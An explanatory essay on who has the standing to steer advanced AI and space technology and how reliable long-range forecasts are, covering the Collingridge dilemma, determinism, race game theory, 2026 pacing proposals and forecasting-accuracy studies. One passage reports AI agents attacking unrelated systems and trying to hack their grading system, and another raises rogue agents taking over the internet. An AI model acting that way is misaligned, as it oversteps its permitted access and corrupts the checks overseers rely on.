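# Who should shape the long-run direction of advanced technology, and how far outcomes can be forecast

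## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Advanced AI and space technology could change how people live for decades or centuries. This raises the questions of who has the standing to steer their long-run course and how well anyone can predict where it leads. Philosophers and political theorists have mostly argued about the first question, and forecasters and historians of technology about the second. Anyone making decisions about these technologies today faces both, so the two questions belong together.

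On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced one such decision. The company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its models' alignment, meaning how well they behave as people intend. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In September, the heads of rival companies had endorsed a slower pace for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

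There was no agreement on where developing AI more slowly or more quickly would lead. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In the same essay, he wrote that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, responded that slowing down would only let adversaries catch up. In their statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who wanted the ability to slow the field acknowledged that it is hard to predict how much faster AI will advance once AI does the research.

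### Control, prediction and the right to decide

The dispute over the delay conflates three questions. The first, about control, is whether anyone can choose the direction of a technology or whether competition and accident determine it. The second, about prediction, is who, if anyone, can tell what would follow from a given choice. The third, about right, is whose choice should count for everyone else.

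In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that people can control the direction of AI but disagrees about who should do so. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. He also agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he does not want Amodei to set the pace, noting that Amodei's company is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection would stand even if all of Amodei's forecasts came true, because accurate forecasts would neither remove the financial interest nor give anyone outside the company a say.

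It is just as easy to confuse the questions in other ways. People may be able to influence where AI leads even if nobody can foresee it, just as a driver in fog can brake without seeing the next bend. The fact that engineers understand the systems best is not enough to show that they may decide for everyone, which needs a separate argument.

### Forecasts, foresight and legitimacy

The debate is about *long-run direction*, the course that a technology and the society using it take over decades or longer. In AI, whether governments ever gain a working means of slowing the whole field counts as long-run direction, while a six-week delay to one model hardly does. In space, whether people end up living permanently away from Earth or leave the work to robots matters more than whether a single Moon lander succeeds.

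A *capability forecast* is a prediction of what a technology will be able to do by a given date. Amodei's claim about curing diseases within ten years is one, if it means that AI will find the cures. A prediction that a rocket will be able to land a crew on Mars by 2040 is another. An *outcome forecast* is a prediction of what society will be like as a result. Amodei also made one of these when he hoped that AI could bring a renaissance of democracy and freedom. An outcome forecast about space might be that settlers on Mars will govern themselves by the end of the century.

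The disease example suggests that an outcome forecast is more than a capability forecast with a few details added. An AI system might design a drug that works, and people might still die of the disease for reasons unrelated to AI, such as years of trials, too high a price or patients refusing the treatment. The science writer Philip Ball gives the older examples of the bicycle, which advanced women's rights, and the car, which led to retail parks on the edges of towns. An engineer in 1900 could have predicted the speed and price of future cars correctly without foreseeing retail parks. Ball also describes a thought experiment by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, who asked readers to imagine that behavioural scientists had predicted social media's effects on mental health and democracy before social media existed. Ball suggests that people might then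 have designed and regulated it differently, though a correct prediction changes nothing unless somebody is able and willing to act on it.

*Foresight*, as planners use the word, means organised thinking about several possible futures to prepare decisions, not to predict which future will happen. A labour ministry could plan both for AI agents that stay unreliable for years and for agents that soon match a competent office worker. A space agency could test its debris rules against an orbit with ten times as many satellites and against one that a single company dominates.

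*Legitimacy* is the right to make decisions that bind others, as distinct from the ability to make good ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The objection would hold even if the trade-off were wise. Similarly, a company that could build a base on Mars and write sensible rules for it would still need to give the residents a reason to obey them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "unilateral authority" for a body that can make decisions within its own field without meaningful checks on its power. A company that sets its own training schedule comes close to this, though it answers to directors and shareholders.

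### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can usually change it easily, but they know too little about the harm it will do to justify interfering. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his conclusion that once the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow".

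Knowledge of a technology's effects comes late because they depend on how people adopt it, which nobody can observe beforehand. Control weakens because of what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which firms, habits and other technologies develop around the new one until changing it means changing all of them.

Car exhaust is a case where the dilemma held. In the 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit discovered that exhaust gases were producing the smog over Los Angeles. By then, car makers had spent decades designing engines and cities had spent decades building roads without knowing this. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article on the dilemma, places smog among the hardest environmental disputes of the past half century. It explains that such late discoveries cause so much trouble because scientists need time to settle a new claim, and meanwhile businesses with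 something to lose join in and present some of their advocacy as scientific disagreement. Regulators did eventually bring exhaust under control, but only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. Collingridge allowed for this, since he called late control costly and slow rather than impossible.

Collingridge argued that if people cannot predict well, they should prefer decisions they can correct. According to Genus and Stirling, this means looking for a low *control cost*, the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. Where decision-makers cannot estimate it, they should favour options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. They should also keep several technical options open and continue looking for errors long after a technology has become established. Collingridge listed warning signs of inflexibility: long lead times, very large units, heavy capital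 spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

Collingridge also noticed that a forecast can help make itself true. Planners who expect demand for electricity to grow will build more power stations. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, which seems to confirm the forecast. He called this the hedging circle. It is a reason to be careful about treating forecasters as mere observers of a direction that other people choose.

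One drawback of the remedy is that small, flexible units give up economies of scale. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people whom a technology will affect, or how to give them real influence against stronger interests. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, suspect that anyone who took his criteria seriously might develop no new technologies at all.

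### The main objection

Critics of the dilemma reply that people sometimes foresee harm early and sometimes change a technology after it is established. Leaded petrol is an example of both. At a US hearing in 1925, many experts warned that adding lead to petrol would probably damage health. An equally effective alcohol additive was available, and experts had judged it cleaner. The European Environment Agency recounts that American industry chose lead anyway and the rest of the world followed. A 1998 international agreement began a European phase-out that ran until 2005.

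This history counts against the claim that early knowledge is always missing. It counts less against the claim about late control, since some seventy years passed between the warning and the European phase-out. People also had a usable warning and a usable alternative at the same time and still did not act, a possibility the dilemma leaves out. For several decades afterwards there was almost no independent research on leaded petrol, so most of what people knew came from the industry and the researchers it paid.

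*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues more generally that early knowledge is often possible because a new technology may do its damage through familiar materials and chemical reactions. Analysts can then work out much of the harm before they understand the technology itself. It also argues that strong control can make up for weak knowledge. In the early 1970s biologists halted the first experiments in recombinant DNA, which combine genes from different organisms, while they assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Civil aviation and nuclear power rely instead on layers of redundant safety equipment, training and procedure, which work even when engineers cannot trace every path to an accident.

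The nuclear example is the boldest because Collingridge thought that nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly. The article counts it as a success because the United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with no projected deaths from radiation. It acknowledges that a few decades may be too short a time to judge rare disasters, that nuclear waste disposal remains unsolved in several countries, and that the biologists may have been lucky. The article expects the dilemma to be most severe where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or where one name covers many loosely related capabilities, such as artificial intelligence.

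Liebert and Schmidt examine the assumptions behind the dilemma. One is that technologies develop along a timeline from early to late, though Collingridge was not very specific about where either stage begins. Another is that only factual predictions about consequences count as knowledge, when people can also examine the purposes that researchers have today. A third is that control is something an outsider, such as a government, does to a technology. Anthropic's delay does not fit this last assumption, since the people who delayed the model were also building it.

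### Who might steer

Several groups have some claim to a say in the long-run direction of AI or space technology. These groups overlap, because an engineer at an AI company is also a member of the public and may own shares in the company.

- Developers have their hands on the controls. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it, although the same sentence gives equal billing to the societies that govern it.
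- Investors pay for the work and lose their money if it fails. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion, as ABC News reported.
- States can make rules that bind everyone within their territory, and the democratic ones answer to voters.
- Technical experts know how the systems work and where they are likely to fail. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask to take the decision themselves. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development.
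- Ethicists study how to weigh harms, benefits and rights, and can spot a value judgement that others have mistaken for a technical one.
- The public has to live with the results. Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 86% supported independent safety standards even at the price of slower development. Ovadya and colleagues add the usual arguments for democracy: that it makes the use of power legitimate, respects people's moral equality and draws on knowledge that a small group would lack.
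- Future people may be the most numerous group, and they have the most to lose from a choice that nobody can reverse. They cannot vote, buy shares or sign a statement, so any claim on their behalf has to come through somebody alive now, who has interests too.

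## Whether anyone can choose the direction of a technology

Anthropic's decision to delay a model makes sense only if a company can change where AI is heading. *Technological determinism* is a family of views that cast doubt on this. In the strong form, the technology fixes the outcome. *Technological Determinism*, a Middlebury college course page, splits this view into two claims: technical development follows a path that culture and politics cannot alter, and the technology then reorganises society in ways that drive its own development further.

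By 2015, "technological determinism" was mostly a term critics used to dismiss other people's claims, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe observed in *On Technological Determinism*. Dafoe wanted a version worth taking seriously, and described a selection mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. People are free to refuse a technology, but competition removes those who do. A firm that declines a cheaper process loses its customers, and a state that declines a better weapon either loses its wars or ends up copying its neighbours. Eventually almost everyone left has the technology.

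Dafoe argued that technological determinists and their opponents can both be right, depending mainly on the scale at which they look. Japan's rulers, for example, shut out most foreign trade from the 1630s and banned the building of ocean-going ships, and for more than two centuries no rival could punish them for it. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had rebuilt its army, navy and industry on Western lines. A historian of any one decade would find people making real choices, but over three centuries Japan's adoption of the steamship looks inevitable.

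The pressure to adopt new technologies also depends on how much competition there is. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, describes a study in which countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more widely among states. Changes in the balance of power came before changes in the rate of adoption, as Dafoe's mechanism would predict. If that mechanism is right, the pressure rises and falls with politics, and people may be able to reduce it.

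### The argument that AI's future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, take the selection form about as far as it will go. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, and somebody invents each one soon after it becomes possible.
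2. When a technology gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, and nothing else does the same job, attempts to prevent it fail.
3. AI that replaces workers entirely will give such an advantage, and AI that merely assists them cannot match it.
4. Therefore AI will replace human labour in virtually every job, and the only choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

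The essay also argues that automation would be good because it would bring cures and wealth, so people should hasten it. It ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. A company that sells automation gains if recruits and regulators believe that resisting it is pointless. That is a reason to look for examples the essay left out, though it doesn't refute any of the premises.

Their evidence for a fixed order is mostly cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. For AI, the authors infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

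Repeated independent invention is strong evidence that few inventors are indispensable, but much weaker evidence about what societies do with an invention. The evidence includes what the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common when they met, such as irrigation, street grids and the concept of zero. But although Mesoamerican potters put wheels on small clay figures, nobody there built carts, probably because there were no animals to pull them. A theory that humanity develops "roughly the same technologies" in roughly the same way is also consistent with petrol with or without lead, a difference that mattered greatly to the people breathing the exhaust. The sample is also biased, because a list of things invented twice leaves out things that people could have invented but never did.

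#### Technologies that people gave up

The claim that restraint fails is the easiest to test against history. Human reproductive cloning is the usual counterexample. Scientists have cloned many mammals, including monkeys, since Dolly the sheep in 1996, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, and many countries ban the attempt. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only one human generation has passed since it became feasible. Their reply seems right. Cloning shows that people can hold back when they have little to gain from going ahead.

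CFCs are a harder case for the essay's argument. These gases were cheap, and companies all over the world used them in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that they would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, every member of the United Nations eventually joined it, and rich countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996. The essay does not discuss CFCs, but it argues that the United States could restrain nuclear power because giving something up is easy when a substitute works about as well for about the same price. That explanation would presumably apply here too. For many uses of CFCs, though, companies only brought the main substitutes to market once regulation had made it profitable. The availability of substitutes therefore cannot fully explain the policy's success, because it was partly a result of the policy.

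Supersonic passenger flight had no substitute. The US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde still carried passengers across the Atlantic in about half the usual time from 1976 until 2003, when its operators retired it without a successor. Fuel costs and the small number of seats contributed at least as much to its end as the law did, which shows that a unique capability can be worth little to the firm that has it. The ban may not be permanent, since President Trump ordered regulators to lift it in 2025.

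#### Technologies that people failed to stop

Barnett and colleagues have good examples to support their view. Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a government back door. The policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

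Their main example is nuclear weapons, which states built because no other weapon was nearly as powerful. But eighty years after the first bomb, only nine states have them, South Africa has dismantled its own, and most of the rest have promised by treaty not to build any. Although restraint didn't prevent the weapons from being built, it has been fairly effective at keeping most countries from acquiring them.

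Efforts to control biological weapons went worse. A 1972 treaty banned them but provided for no inspections, so governments had no way to check compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous programme.

A narrower version of the premise still holds. Societies rarely give up a technology completely when it offers a large, quick advantage that they cannot get another way. The authors accept that delay and regulation may be possible. This concession is important because the long-run direction of a technology includes when it arrives, who controls it and under what rules.

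#### Whether AI must replace workers

The authors compare two ways of cleaning a room to argue that full automation will beat assistance. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be there, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is plausible for cleaning, but extending it to nearly every job assumes that customers and the law will treat a machine's work as equivalent to a person's. A country could, for instance, insist on human judges even though they would be slower.

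Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies that societies can practise differential technology development, advancing some technologies ahead of others. (Drago co-founded an AI company, Workshop Labs, so both sides of this exchange have commercial interests.) Jan Kulveit objects that the original argument ignores how collective agency might change. Humanity coordinates badly at present, but a civilisation that acted more deliberately could choose which of the possible technologies to pursue. Past failures to steer technology therefore don't show that it will always be impossible. This objection offers less support to anyone who wants to slow AI in the next few years, because coordination would have to improve within that time.

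### How belief in inevitability affects the outcome

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea that AI must transform humanity back to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge claimed that people could be more certain of the transformation than of the technical process that would cause it. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he added that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, because there would be so much to gain from them. The conviction has outlasted Vinge's movement, and in 2021 Sam Altman called the coming future "unstoppable".

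Drawing on this history, Fisher and Severini warn that believing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks) is inevitable gives governments and companies a strong reason to get there first, and that their haste helps bring it about. Collingridge found the same loop in forecasts of electricity demand. Fisher and Severini argue that governments and others would have more room to act if the forecast were less certain. Dotson (2015) connects such beliefs to an older worry among scholars of technology that determinism is antidemocratic because it persuades citizens that certain technologies are unavoidable.

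The history shows that influential people held the belief and that it gives a motive for racing. It doesn't show how much of the race the belief explains, since companies would also compete for the ordinary profits from selling AI. Dafoe, who now works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, responded to a similar complaint on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said that groups hoping to shape history need an accurate picture of what is possible, so that they put their effort where it will have a lasting effect. The two positions are compatible, because a campaigner can take competitive pressure seriously without telling people that it makes the outcome inevitable.

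### The race as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described a growing consensus among American AI developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In the table below, two companies each choose whether to pace their work or race. Each cell gives company A's payoff and then company B's, in made-up units.

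| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing if company B paces, and 2 by racing and 1 by pacing if B races. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 when they could each have had 3 by pacing. Trust doesn't help in a single round, because a company that was certain its rival would pace would still race. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a regulator with the power to fine.

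In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue that this is the wrong game. They prefer the *stag hunt*, named after a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. In AI, the stag stands for a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare for the lead one company can take by racing on alone.

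| Stag hunt | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that the 3s and 4s are swapped, because a shared slowdown is now worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Each company now does best to match what the other does. Both pacing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pacing. Pacing is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pacing is better for A when *p* is above one half.

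If slowing down alone would be a disaster, A needs to be much more confident that B will slow down too. When the payoff for slowing down alone falls from 1 to −5, A must be more than 87.5% sure. Coordination is also harder with more players. If each of five rivals is independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

Landemore and Tang see two such hunts, one inside the other. American companies race each other, the United States races China, and the fear that China will win is the main American argument against binding rules at home. Since the players in a stag hunt would rather cooperate, they do not need a world government to force them. They need assurance, which takes verification and a witness whom every party finds credible. Independent evaluators inside the companies could supply some of the verification. But a rival government has little reason to trust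 evaluators whom the companies engage and who judge them against thresholds the companies have set. (For the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly.)

Whether companies slow down together depends on how each one ranks the outcomes. A company that thinks the danger is slight will prefer a solo lead to a shared slowdown, as in the prisoner's dilemma, even if its rival prefers the shared slowdown, as in the stag hunt. The first company will race whatever its rival does, and the rival, knowing this, will race too. Verification can let each side see what the other is doing, but it cannot convince either side that winning the race is dangerous.

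### The calls to slow down in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system grading them. He proposed evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

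*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk backed the call the same day. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same pledge about evaluators. Musk's entire response was "Dario is right". These endorsements don't show which game the companies are playing, because even in a prisoner's dilemma each player would like the others to slow down. The evaluator pledge is better evidence because it requires a sacrifice and makes cheating harder.

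Anthropic gave up more by delaying. It postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Because Anthropic held back only one training run and continued its research, the delay had a tiny effect on the progress of the whole field. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI development, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

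In the same model, a waiting period has a larger effect. During this period, a company may not use a new AI model to help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to Lifland, keeping to it throughout the coming acceleration would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, less than the extra year or two he had hoped for. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the delay is so short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

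Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure is not independent confirmation. That group's own dates have also changed considerably. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, whereas the most bullish of them had previously given only even odds of this before 2029. These are reasons not to take "two to three days" literally. The reasoning behind the number is more reliable than the number itself, because postponing one run will not delay a field that keeps experimenting.

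A single company therefore has very little power over when dangerous capabilities arrive. It has more power over what its own models are like when that happens, which was the point of the delay. It may also influence its rivals. Amodei calls this a "race to the top." He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take an interest in the practice. The use of embedded evaluators has spread in a similar way. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge within hours, and a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry.

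Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into the race for superintelligence by joining it, and could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks the leader has more influence for the better on the others. He also rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, which is the selection argument again. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. In his group's view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so no American company could achieve that slowdown by waiting on its own.

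## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Both sides of the argument about slowing AI rely on forecasts, and one way to decide how far to trust those forecasts is to look at how earlier ones turned out. This is difficult because a single outcome can't show whether a 30% chance was the right estimate, and nobody can check a 25-year forecast until 25 years have passed.

### How to score a probability

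Researchers usually grade forecasts with the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question it is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecaster's probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

One miss is weak evidence against a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance. If it happens, the score is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, which looks very bad. If it doesn't, the score is 0.01. But events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so even a forecaster who judged the odds perfectly would score 0.81 on a tenth of such questions and average 0.09 over all of them.

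A pattern of misses is much stronger evidence of poor forecasting than a single miss. If a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each and five of them happen, either the forecasts were poor or something with about a 1 in 600 chance occurred. Related events provide weaker evidence, because someone who misjudges one thing, such as how fast AI is improving, may get ten questions about AI wrong as a result, which is closer to making one mistake than ten.

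The Brier score measures a mix of two skills. *Calibration* is the match between probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell the events that will happen from the ones that won't. Suppose it rains in a town on 40 days out of 100. Ben says 40% every morning, so he is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Ann says 70% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 28 of them. She says 20% on the other 60, and it rains on 12. Ann is perfectly calibrated too, and her forecasts do help people choose a day. Her average Brier score is 0.18, which is better than Ben's 0.24.

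The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the forecaster gave a randomly chosen rainy day a higher probability of rain than a randomly chosen dry day, counting a tie as half. Ben gets 0.5, the same as guessing, and Ann gets 0.75. A forecaster who ranked every rainy day above every dry one would get 1.

### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

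Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wanted to know how much it should rely on long-range forecasts, so Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, tried to find out how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He found that most existing arguments relied on anecdotes. Believers in long-range forecasting cite a few predictions that look brilliant in hindsight, while skeptics cite a few that were badly wrong. Muehlhauser hoped to do better by scoring large collections of old forecasts, and he commissioned a study of them, but he concluded that he could learn little of value that way.

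Some of the forecasts were precise enough to check. One from 1972 was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000; it reached about 370. Another, from 1980, was that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000; it was about 6.1 billion. Other forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Another from that year was that automation would progress by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", with no definition to settle whether a chess computer would qualify.

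Judging even a precise forecast requires knowing how confident the forecaster was. A forecaster who is right half the time has done badly if she was 90% sure of every answer, but well if she was 50% sure. Past forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and different readers would have understood very different odds from words like "likely" or "possibly". Hardly anyone recorded what a naive method would have predicted, so a long list of successes might only mean that the questions were easy. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever checked the answers.

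The accuracy of long-range forecasts was mostly unknown, rather than known to be poor. Many people cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research from the 1980s and 1990s for the claim that experts do no better than chance beyond about five years. Muehlhauser pointed out that when Tetlock published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

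### Forecasts of bombs and borders, 25 years on

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, whose deadlines have now passed. In 1988, 13 forecasters judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question and also judged 40 possible border changes through secession, war or negotiation. Across both years, 15 forecasters counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group counted as specialists in border conflicts. The rest were highly educated generalists.

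Tetlock chose slow-moving variables to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Nobody can name the American president 25 years ahead, so asking that would only favor the view that long-range forecasting is impossible. Asking whether Iceland will build a nuclear weapon would be just as uninformative, because the answer is too easy to predict. Nuclear status and national borders do change, though rarely, and scholars know something about what changes them. Over 25 years, the answer turned out to be "yes" for 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions.

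The table gives the average Brier scores of the 25-year forecasts. The "no change" rule assigns every event a probability of zero. The "base rate" rule assigns every event the frequency with which such events actually happened, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| 25-year forecasts | Specialists | Generalists | No change | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
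| Border changes | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Everyone beat both rules, so the forecasters had some predictive skill even 25 years ahead. Only the proliferation specialists did better than the generalists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, compared how well the groups distinguished events that happened from those that didn't, as measured by AUC. On proliferation, the specialists' AUC hardly fell, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from about 0.86 to about 0.75.

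The specialists' advantage came both from countries that built a bomb and from countries that didn't. On average they gave Pakistan a 71% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years and North Korea 72%, while the generalists gave them 51% and 52%. They also gave lower probabilities to countries that never built a bomb, such as Taiwan (1%, against the generalists' 7%) and Saudi Arabia (6%, against 14%). Their worst miss was Iran, which they put at 52%, slightly above the generalists.

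#### Why expertise helped with one and not the other

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that how much expertise helps depends on *causal regularity*, meaning how consistently the same causes lead to the same result. Expertise helps most when regularity is moderate. If the causes are very regular, generalists can see the pattern too, and if they are very irregular, nobody can. Nuclear proliferation is fairly regular. A country needs certain materials, engineers, money and a motive strong enough to outweigh sanctions, and a specialist can check for each of these. Borders change for many different local reasons, so a scholar of Quebec's separatists has no obvious advantage in judging the dispute between Ethiopia and Eritrea.

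Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, adds that nuclear proliferation is a technical subject. Someone who follows Iran's programme in the newspapers is likely to miss or misread important details, and the generalists in the study seem to have thought that building a bomb was easier than it is. Poast also doubts that yes-or-no forecasts are the right kind to grade. In 1990 John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war. Critics count this as a failure, but Mearsheimer had assumed in a footnote that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, so the prediction remains untested.

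The study is small and has other weaknesses, which Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The forecasters had about a minute for each country and could choose only multiples of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. The period was also fairly calm. But the specialists kept their advantage when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, which suggests that it did not depend on that one outcome.

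#### Risks that add up, and wars that didn't happen

Long-range forecasters also have to add up risk over time, which people tend to do badly. If the chance of an event is *f* in each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. Most forecasters who started with a five-year probability of 10% or more raised their estimates for later years by less than the formula implies. The proliferation specialists' estimates came closest to the formula.

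In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues also asked how likely someone was to use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Proliferation specialists put the chance at 11% on average, and the other forecasters at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. But if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against the others' 0.73 (lower is better). When a period passes without nuclear use, forecasters who gave it a low probability score well, whether or not they judged the danger correctly.

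If a disaster happens, the Brier score barely separates a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance from one who gave it 0.1%, because their penalties are 0.98 and 0.998. Tetlock and colleagues would therefore score forecasts of catastrophes with logarithms. When the event happens, the penalty is −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave it, so the same two forecasters get 4.6 and 6.9.

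The two groups' forecasts of nuclear war converged over longer periods. The specialists gave it a 29% chance within the first 50 years and 40% within 100, while the others gave 30% and 42%. The researchers had identified the better forecasters, but this made almost no difference to the estimate for 2097.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group with which Tetlock is affiliated, ran a tournament to test whether the same is true of AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity. It recruited 169 people. Some were *domain experts*, specialists in the field of the question, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusual accuracy in short-range forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others reaching to 2100. By the middle of 2025, the outcomes of 38 short-range questions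 were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

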